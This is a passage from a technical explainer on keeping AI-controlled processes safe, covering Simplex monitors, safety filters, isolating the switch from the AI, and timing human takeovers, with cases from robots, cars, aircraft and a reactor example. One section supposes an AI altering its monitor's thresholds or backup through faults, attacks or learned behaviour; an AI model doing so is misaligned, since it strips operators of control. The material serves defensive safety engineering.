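The overshoot is held at 4 °C in the table, although a faster rise would probably increase it too. At 3 °C a second, the furnace will exceed its limit even if the monitor, the switch and the backup all work as designed.

A cautious designer would use the fastest credible rise, but this lowers the switching point. If the furnace gives its best yield at 385 °C, a switching point of 381 °C will keep the AI out of the range where it is most useful. The monitor could instead measure the rate and adjust the switching point continuously. But if two readings half a second apart are each wrong by 1 °C in opposite directions, the calculated rate will be wrong by 4 °C a second. Averaging over a longer period reduces this error but adds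 a delay, which the margin must also cover.

Equipment failures can also make the assumed rate wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. If the furnace's cooling fan loses half its power, the backup may take longer to act and leave a larger overshoot. The monitor therefore needs to check the equipment the backup depends on and, when that equipment is weak, switch to the backup earlier or stop the AI from starting at all.

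### A safety proof on a real robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) required a delivery robot to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They used two conventional path-following controllers as backups and calculated the states from which each could recover. Every 0.05 seconds, a monitor predicted the state that the main controller's command would lead to and switched to a backup if that state was not recoverable.

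They first ran 4,000 simulations using the same simplified equations as the proof, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, so looking one control step ahead was enough. They then used a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, where looking one step ahead let the robot stray by up to 3.3 metres. On the physical robot, the largest deviation was 11.4 metres.

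The researchers dealt with this by looking further ahead. With a lookahead of 0.5 seconds, the physical robot stayed within the limit when it had one backup. When it could switch between the two backups, it broke the limit 3 times in 43 interventions, with a largest deviation of 1.11 metres. With a lookahead of 0.75 seconds, it never broke the limit and stayed within 0.7 metres of its path.

Finally, they let a neural network drive the robot with a lookahead of 0.6 seconds. The network had been trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. Three runs are too few to show much about rare failures. The researchers also chose the lookahead by trial and error, so the evidence for the real robot comes from tests as well as the proof. They propose adding wheel slip and motor delays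 to the equations so that a future proof covers them.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and corrects only the unsafe part of its command. If the delivery robot is steering correctly but going too fast for a bend, a filter can reduce its speed and leave the steering alone, whereas a switch would replace both. The reactor plant's set-point limiter is a simple filter with fixed bounds.

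A filter preserves more of the AI's performance, but the correction can be hard to calculate. Jäger and colleagues explain that filters commonly solve an optimisation problem at every control step to find the smallest change that makes the command safe. For a complicated process, the computer may not finish in time, or the constraints may conflict and leave no solution. Near the edge of the safe region, the corrections may also turn on and off rapidly and wear out motors or valves.

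A third option is blending, which mixes the AI's commands with the backup's and gives the backup more weight as danger approaches. The change of control is smoother, but the two commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal mixture drives straight into it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining filters and switches. A filter can correct an isolated unsafe action, and a switch can take over when the assumptions behind the AI's use no longer hold. In the reactor plant, the filter would lower a proposed 188 °C to 185 °C, and the switch would change to the fixed schedule if the raw material contained too much of the impurity.

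### Simplex with neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two systems that use both approaches and described them in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In the first, a small neural network balanced a rod upright on a motor-driven arm. The backup was a conventional controller, and the monitor checked the rod every 2 milliseconds. The monitor calculated an index from the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm. The index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region where, by the researchers' calculations, the backup could still recover.

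The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control only when the index fell to 0.1, a wide hysteresis gap. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability. The backup steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. The monitor also checked for late outputs, because a correct command that arrives too late can be as harmful as a wrong one. In 10,000 measurements, the longest delay was 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle.

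As a shortcut, this monitor checked the rod's current state instead of predicting the next one. A single bad command could in principle have moved the rod past the point of recovery between two checks. The researchers report that this never happened in their tests, probably because their estimate of the set of recoverable states was cautious, but they advise other designers to account for the risk.

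The second system was a wheeled rover that a neural network drove along a 20-metre corridor. The monitor measured the distance to walls and obstacles with LiDAR, a laser sensor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety controller acted as a filter, limiting the rover's speed first to 1.5 metres a second and then to 1. At the shortest distance it acted as a switch and stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

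When Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds of detecting it. They also tested stopping distances at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres a second. They present these as individual runs, which show that the mechanism works but not how often it fails.

### Why the switch must be separate from the AI

The AI's commands should reach the valves or motors only through the switch. If the AI could also control them directly, it could keep acting on the process after the monitor had selected the backup. The AI must not be able to change the monitor's thresholds or the backup's program, whether through a software fault, a cyber attack or behaviour it learned in training.

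In both of Nesti and colleagues' systems, a program called a hypervisor divides one computer chip into two isolated compartments. In the rover, the neural network runs in a compartment with internet access. The other, the safety compartment, has no internet access and contains the monitor, the backup and the connection to the motors. The network can only write its proposed command to a memory area that the safety compartment reads. To imitate an attack, the researchers used the internet connection to double the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres a second. The safety controller slowed the rover in the bends, and it reached the end without an emergency stop.

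This design separates the code better than it separates the sensors or the power. The network gets its distance measurements from the same LiDAR as the monitor, so if the LiDAR missed an obstacle, both would receive wrong data. The two compartments also share a chip, so one hardware or power failure could stop the AI, the monitor and the backup together. The researchers chose one chip over separate computers to save space, weight and power, which is reasonable for a small rover but harder to justify for a reactor.

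In the reactor plant, the monitor should have its own thermometer and power supply. Engineers can also design the switch to keep the AI connected only while it receives a regular signal from the monitor. If the signal stops for any reason, the switch selects the backup. The backup needs a power supply that survives the same failure, or the valves need springs that move them to a safe position. Some shared causes of failure will remain, such as a fire in the control cabinet, and the safety case must include an estimate of how much they add to the accident rate.

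### A backup that uses information from the AI

A strictly separate backup has to be very cautious because it has little information about its surroundings. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in self-driving cars. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, checks for obstacles that the car's AI has missed. Its LiDAR detector uses geometry instead of machine learning, and it provably finds any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no information about where the lanes are, so the car may brake hard for something harmless beside the road.

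Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the AI's estimate of the lane markings. That layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. It can also alert the AI to an obstacle and let it plan a new route before braking.

Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use an AI output only if it neither feeds into the function being checked nor depends on it. The safety layer can use lane detection, for example, because the car's obstacle detector doesn't use its result. A program that prepares images for the obstacle detector would break the rule, because a fault in that program could both hide an obstacle and corrupt the check for it.

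The researchers tested three systems in a driving simulator, running each system ten times for each obstacle position. In every run, they made the AI behave as if the obstacle were not there.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

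The AI alone finished the second task in about 10.5 seconds, while the other two took about 15 when they finished. With the obstacle in the car's lane, both Simplex systems stopped safely but never completed the route. In a separate simulator, the researchers tested whether the AI could plan around an obstacle that the safety layer had reported. The AI completed 29 of 39 routes.

The proof assumes that obstacles don't move towards the car, that no sensor fails and that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, so relying on lane detection does not weaken the original guarantee. But their equations show that this reliance raises the risk of an accident when lane and obstacle detection both fail, a case the guarantee doesn't cover. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the lane fault alone causes an accident 30% of the time,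 an unchecked missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and the lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time, the accident probability is 30% with Perception Simplex, about 62% with Synergistic Simplex and 93% with the AI alone.

The two faults may well occur together. In the test system, a single neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data. Neither output depends on the other in the software, but fog or an unfamiliar road could spoil both. A designer using this method should measure how often both outputs fail together, just as they would for two monitors that vote.

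### Three systems in service

The best-known automatic fallback in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), contains no AI. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. The pilot takes the place of the high-performance controller, and the backup is a fixed escape manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The system continually calculates the path this manoeuvre would follow and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the manoeuvre when that path is about to come too close to the ground, because the aircraft is then at the edge of the recoverable set.

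The designers made Auto GCAS wait until almost the last moment to pull up because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. They ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, who can override the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. Auto GCAS pulled it up and he regained consciousness. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. They have no comparison group, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would very probably have died. The system needs an accurate position and can only avoid ground that appears on its map.

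In August 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced a system in which a neural network directly controlled the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the most efficient settings that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions it was too uncertain about. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

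In DeepMind's system for cooling data centres, AI control ended when the safety constraints were violated or when an operator chose to end it, which operators could do at any time. The system then switched back to the conventional rules that data centres already used for cooling, gradually to avoid sudden changes. By DeepMind's own figures, energy savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after several months. In 2022 its researchers reported smaller savings, of about 9% and 13%, from live trials of a related system at two other facilities. Cooling suits automatic fallback because temperatures change slowly, engineers can measure the limits and a proven backup already exists.

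The chemical industry's best-known example gives less detail about its fallback. For 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI control a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. The AI used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and adjusted valves to maintain product quality and liquid levels while making good use of waste heat. Yokogawa reported that the products met their standards. In 2023, after about a year of operation, it reported that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were about 40% lower than under manual control.

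Yokogawa did not specify a numerical trigger for leaving AI control in its announcements. Conventional controllers had not managed the task, so the established alternative was for operators to set the valves by hand, and returning to that method would mean handing control to a person. The column is therefore weak evidence about automatic fallback, although it is good evidence that an AI can control a difficult process for a long time. It also shows that AI may be most valuable for tasks that have no simple backup.

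### Tasks without a backup or a measurable limit

The main objection to using Simplex for AI that interprets images or language is that engineers have no simple, verified program to take over from the AI. They can verify a controller that keeps a furnace below 400 °C, but they have no equivalent for reading a mammogram or summarising an emergency procedure. There is also no sensor that measures whether a summary has left out a vital warning.

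The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the AI. The LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex cannot tell a pedestrian from a parked van, but it can detect an obstacle, which is enough to stop the car. Stopping is useful only where it leads to a safe state. If the plant's procedure assistant fails, its backup can display the original procedure text. This is slower to read, so operators must be able to respond to alarms in time without the assistant.

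Designers can also check the backup's plan during operation instead of verifying the whole backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that such checks can replace the advance proof, which would allow designers to use a powerful controller, even another neural network, as the backup. Jäger and colleagues note that the calculations may take too long on a small onboard computer, in which case the system falls back on a stored plan. The method still needs a limit to check against and a good model of the process.

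Some tasks have measurable limits that designers have not written down. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that were safe from moment to moment but would make its mission fail, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. In 108 simulated drives per method, a conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only for physical dangers such as collisions, detected none of these faults. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor.

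The researchers then added a monitor that predicted whether the car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its fuel budget. The success rate rose to 73%, though more than a quarter of the missions still failed. The improvement came from turning a vague aim into conditions that a program could calculate. A chemical plant could similarly predict whether product quality or remaining coolant will stay within set limits, and keep the temperature trip as a separate limit.

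Zheng and colleagues propose a similar approach for language and vision models. The AI would convert what it sees into an explicit list of objects and relationships, which conventional software could check against written rules. They acknowledge that if the AI leaves a pedestrian off the list, the software can reason correctly from a wrong description of the scene. They also note that an instruction such as "select a safe landing site" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, and that a monitor cannot observe some properties. Their article sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

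In the reactor plant, a program could check that the assistant's summary contains every line marked as a warning in the original procedure. That check would have caught the missing instruction about the stirrer, but not a summary that included the warning and put the steps in the wrong order. An automatic fallback cannot protect against errors that no monitor can detect, so the designer has to limit what the AI may do.

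## Handing control to a person in time

An automatic fallback needs a verified backup, and many tasks that designers give to AI have none. For those tasks, control has to pass to a person, who may have spent hours doing little but watching. The trigger has to fire early enough for that person to become effective, so the designer needs to know how long that takes.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose the reactor's AI has chosen 185 °C for a raw material that needs 178 °C, and a trigger fires when the temperature passes 187 °C. The handover then has seven steps. The times below are invented and assume a slow operator.

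| Step | In the reactor plant | What can go wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The monitor confirms the high temperature on three readings | The trigger fires late | 20 s |
| Alert | A horn sounds and a message appears | The operator takes it for a routine alarm | 5 s |
| Look | The operator stops other work and finds the right display | The operator is on the phone | 35 s |
| Understand | The operator works out that the new material runs hotter | The operator settles on the wrong cause | 120 s |
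| Decide | The operator chooses 178 °C | The operator hesitates | 30 s |
| Act | The operator enters the new set-point | The operator changes the wrong reactor | 20 s |
| Confirm | The operator and the display agree on who has control | Two operators each think the other has it | 10 s |

These steps take four minutes, and the extra cooling takes another four to work. If the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, the reactor has 13 minutes before the protection system trips at 200 °C, which leaves five minutes to spare. At 2 °C a minute it has six and a half minutes, so the handover fails even if everyone follows the plan. If the temperature rises faster than about 1.6 °C a minute, the plant needs an earlier trigger or an automatic fallback.

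Something also has to control the reactor during those four minutes, so disconnecting the AI is not enough, as with the stop button. At the alert, the plant could lower the set-point to a tested value and wait for the operator to confirm. Pilots mark the moment of transfer with fixed phrases, such as "You have control" and "I have control".

### How ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes the transfer

The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines terms for transferring control. A controller is an authorised person or other external agent that controls the AI system. A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a software function. Engagement of control means that a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement means that a controller releases them.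 A transfer of control consists of both.

These definitions let a designer check the order of events at every control point. If the AI releases the reactor's set-point before the operator takes it over, nobody holds it in between. If the operator takes it over before the AI has released it, both may send values to the same valve. An AI may also hold several control points, so an operator who takes over the temperature may not realise that the AI still sets the feed rate.

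ISO/IEC add that engagement can include a confirmation, and that a transfer does not itself apply any control. An operator can therefore complete the transfer correctly without doing anything to cool an overheating reactor. The specification also classes uncertain states as unsafe, so a reactor would be in an unsafe state if its crew could not tell who was controlling it, even if its temperature were normal.

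An AI system is controllable only if it shows its state to the controller and accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. It fails the first condition if its screen freezes and the second if its network cable is cut. ISO/IEC ask for transfers of control within "reasonable" limits of time and complexity but leave the designer to work out the number of seconds.

### Budgeting for slow and busy people

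Most people respond to a handover fairly quickly and a few take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the operators' takeover times have a median of 8 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The time within which a given share of people take over is then

8 × e^(0.5 × *z*),

where *z* is the corresponding point on the standard bell curve, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. The 95th percentile is about 18 seconds and the 99th about 26.

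If a designer allows 20 seconds, about 33 handovers in every 1,000 would come too late, even though the average is only 9 seconds. The logarithm of 20/8 is 0.916. Dividing that by 0.5 gives 1.83 standard deviations, and 3.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

Small changes in the operators' condition have large effects on this share:

| Operators | Median | Log standard deviation | Share missing 20 seconds |
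|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 s | 0.5 | 3.3% |
| Faster | 6 s | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| More consistent | 8 s | 0.4 | 1.1% |
| Busy with something else | 12 s | 0.5 | 15% |

If operators are busy during one handover in five, the overall miss rate rises to 5.7%, and more than half of the misses happen when operators are busy. The rate may be higher in a real plant, because a disturbance that makes the AI give up control often sets off other alarms. To cover 99% of busy operators, the time budget would have to be about 38 seconds, nearly five times the original median.

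The formula still works only if somebody eventually responds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) warn that accidents may come from extreme cases far outside any measured distribution, such as a driver asleep at the wheel. No time budget is long enough for an operator who never responds, so the design also needs to specify what the system does when the budget runs out.

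### Measured takeover times

Most of the measurements come from driving simulators. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, measured from the request or the hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles).

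Much of this variation comes from motivation. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds when a collision was imminent and 3.95 seconds when nothing was urgent. Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check their mirrors and settle into their seats. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) estimates that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. A longer warning therefore gives drivers more time even though they respond more slowly.

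Takeover times have a very wide spread when there is no urgency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to watch the automation or read a newspaper, then take control when prompted. Drivers who were reading were slower and varied more. Times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advised designers to work from the range instead of the average.

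Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which comes closer to showing cause and effect:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
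| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are each based on five or fewer studies. Conditions with longer average takeover times also tended to have a wider spread, so holding a phone probably lengthens the slowest takeovers as well as the average.

Drivers can take over faster on real roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across the manufacturers. Such reports come mainly from test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so they provide little evidence of how quickly a driver who is reading would take over.

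A driver's quick first movement may also achieve little. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing further to avoid a collision. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of 364 drivers using systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle in front when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

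Wang and Zhou's figures show that the driver's reaction time covers only part of the dangerous period. The takeover may not have caused the extra danger, since drivers tend to step in when a gap is already closing. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, drivers had started to act before the system disengaged, so most of them had noticed the problem themselves.

A 2013 study of airline pilots gives similar evidence about surprise. The psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded promptly and much alike when the events came as they did in training. Their responses were slower and more varied when the same events came unexpectedly, so regular training had prepared them less well for emergencies than for tests.

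The shape of the distribution and the direction of the effects carry over to the reactor, but the figures themselves cannot go straight into its time budget. Driving researchers measure the time until the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or pedal, whereas the reactor's operator has to understand a chemical process before acting.

### What helps people take over

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into the predicted takeover time and a buffer for dealing with the problem afterwards. In the studies they compared, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, while the recommended budgets left a further 6 seconds. A designer who budgets only for the takeover may therefore leave out the larger part of the time needed.

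Some cars on sale give the driver too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that two real vehicles, tested in conditions their lane-keeping could not handle, requested a takeover about half a second before leaving the lane. Almost no driver can respond that quickly, though one who was already watching the road might have intervened before the request.

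A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may take it for a false alarm and not respond if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Handing over control in stages reduces this problem. As the impurity in the reactor's feed rises past 1.5%, the display could announce that a handover is likely within ten minutes. At 1.8%, the AI could stop raising the set-point and the operator could start following the process closely. By the time the level reaches 2%, the operator has already checked and understood most of what they need to. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who recommend such multi-stage requests. It also cites others who found that drivers in some situations can hardly ever regain stable control, and who would have the car stop without asking the driver to take over.

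The display should show why the AI is giving up control, what it did last and how long the operator has. If it shows only "AI unavailable", the operator has to investigate, while "Impurity 2.1%, limit 2%, set-point lowered to 178 °C" gives most of what they would find. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that plans ahead, predicts situations the automation can't handle and explains them to the driver in words. The paper describes an experiment but reports no results, so it is reasonable to expect such explanations to help, but the paper doesn't show that they do. A long explanation could also take as much time to read as it saves.

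### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Its autopilot was conventional automation, not AI. Eight minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

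One of the co-pilots announced within about two seconds that he had the controls, an excellent takeover time by the standards of the driving studies. But he pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed from 35,000 to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. The aircraft had been in steady flight, so keeping roughly the same attitude and thrust would have kept it flying while the crew worked out the fault. The airspeed readings recovered in about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

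A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The warning later became misleading because the computers rejected very low airspeeds as invalid and silenced it. It stopped in the deepest part of the stall and started again when the crew lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The co-pilots also lost track of who was flying. One took control, and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not identify the stall in time either. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

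France's accident investigation bureau, in its final report of 2012, pointed to the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also criticised the cockpit for not clearly showing that the speed measurements disagreed, although the computers had detected this. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, but the accident shows that designers cannot settle for a handover that many pilots can manage.

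### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

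The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms had been making the cars brake violently. The software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The employee had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

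The US National Transportation Safety Board found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. The employee had looked at the phone for about a third of the trip. Uber had recordings of its drivers but seldom reviewed them, and some months earlier it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

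Uber could accept a one-second delay only because it relied on the employee to handle emergencies, yet the software did not alert the employee until it was too late. That left the employee to do the detecting, one of the seven steps. In the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, people could not keep up that kind of watching for more than about half an hour. Blaming the employee, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, is fair, but it would not have protected other pedestrians from other bored drivers.

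### When every car asks at once

When the software in a Waymo driverless taxi can't reliably determine how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers while the software stays in control of the car. This is a request for help rather than a full handover, but it also depends on a person being available.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests peaked suddenly and a backlog built up, leaving cars waiting in junctions and adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day. It said it had introduced the requests as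 a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how average demand misleads. Suppose each of 500 cars asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. That makes 250 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep just over four people busy, so a staff of eight looks generous. Now a power cut makes 200 cars ask at the same moment. If *n* requests arrive together, each takes *s* minutes and *k* people answer them, the last car gets its answer after

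*n* × *s* / *k* minutes,

which here is 25 minutes. To answer every car within two minutes, the company would need 100 people, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

The same problem can arise in a control room. Suppose one operator looks after ten reactors, and each needs a person 1% of the time, at random. Two or more would need attention together only 0.4% of the time, or about 34 hours in an 8,000-hour year. But if all ten receive the same contaminated raw material, all ten triggers fire at once. Each handover takes four minutes, the cooling takes four more to work, and the reactors trip after 13, so the operator can save two reactors and the protection system stops the other eight.

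Hiring enough operators for the peak is rarely practical, so designers have to reduce the number of people needed when one fault affects many machines at once. A supervisor can make one decision for a whole group, such as telling every car that the power is out or lowering all ten set-points with one command. Waymo took this approach when it announced that it would give its cars information about outages. The system can also put the most urgent cases first in the queue. The rest have to be safe while they wait, for example with a car parked at the kerb rather than stopped in the middle of a junction.

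### Losing the skill to take over

A timely handover doesn't help if the person can no longer do the job. Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, and the best-known recent evidence involving AI comes from a study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

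*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of the appointment determined whether an examination used the AI. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and other factors.

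The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less attentive without them. But they observed a change over time without a comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a researcher in medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had also risen sharply, from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload could have left doctors tired or hurried, and so more likely to miss things. He and other critics also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months.

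The study also reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI's help, a smaller share than before they used it. Loss of skill alone does not easily explain this drop, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever AI is in routine use, but its evidence is too weak to show how fast skill declines.

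Some skills may also fade more than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of its automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had mostly survived long disuse. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Those who reported that their minds wandered during automated flight tended to do worse. The reactor's operator may similarly remember how to enter a set-point but forget how to choose one.

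### Practice with the AI off

Real handovers seldom give operators enough practice. Suppose the reactor's trigger fires eight times a year and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then takes over about once every seven or eight months, and a better AI would make the gap longer. Monthly drills would give each crew twelve practice handovers a year.

A useful drill removes the AI's displays as well as its control, because an operator who can still see the AI's forecast isn't working without the AI. Some drills should start without warning, at night or while the operator is busy with something else, since those are the slowest cases. The trainer times each of the seven steps and compares the slowest crew, not the average one, with the time budget. If crews take six minutes where the design allows four, the plant has to change the trigger or restrict the AI until they improve. Zhang and colleagues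 found that drivers were a second faster on their second attempt, which supports practice, but both attempts were in the same experiment, so the result doesn't show how long the gain lasts.

Operators should practice handling dangerous faults in simulators, but they can do routine practice on the real process. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. After Air France 447 and other accidents, it also required simulator training in stalls and in flying with unreliable airspeed. A hospital could similarly have doctors do some examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate. Running the reactor without the AI for one shift a week would slightly reduce yield.

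Such practice carries a risk wherever the AI is better than the person. On a day without AI, a doctor may miss an adenoma that the AI would have marked, and a hospital has to weigh that against what would happen to all its patients if the system failed for a week. Doctors could keep some practice without denying anyone the AI by examining each section of bowel before the AI's marks appear. Operators can likewise write down their own set-point before they see the AI's. This exercises the judgement that Casner's pilots had lost, although it doesn't prepare operators for an emergency.

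### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers and some airlines have been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during cruise on long flights while the other rests. Supporters argue that little happens in cruise and that automation does most of the flying. EASA had a research consortium study the idea and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot flying alone in cruise is as safe as two.

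When one pilot flies while the other rests, most of the difficulties involve handing over control. If the flying pilot fell ill or fell asleep, the aircraft would have to detect it and wake the resting pilot. A person woken from deep sleep may be slow and confused for many minutes (sleep inertia). Until the second pilot is ready, no one checks the first pilot's actions for mistakes. There is also no pilot at the controls when the flying pilot uses the toilet.

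The captain of Air France 447 had been out of the cockpit for less than ten minutes when the emergency began. He returned within a minute and a half and had two colleagues to brief him, but he still could not work out what was happening before the aircraft hit the sea. A pilot alone in cruise would have no second person at the controls during that minute and a half. EASA's conclusion applies to today's cockpits and does not settle whether better automation could make up for the missing pilot. To change that conclusion, a manufacturer would have to show that the aircraft can fly safely without a pilot's help for as long as the slowest resting pilot needs to wake up, reach the seat and understand the situation.

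## Choosing the safe state and the conditions for restart

When an AI loses control of a process, the process needs a safe state, which is a condition it can stay in for a stated length of time without causing harm. Disconnecting the AI is safe only if whatever remains in control can keep the process in such a state.

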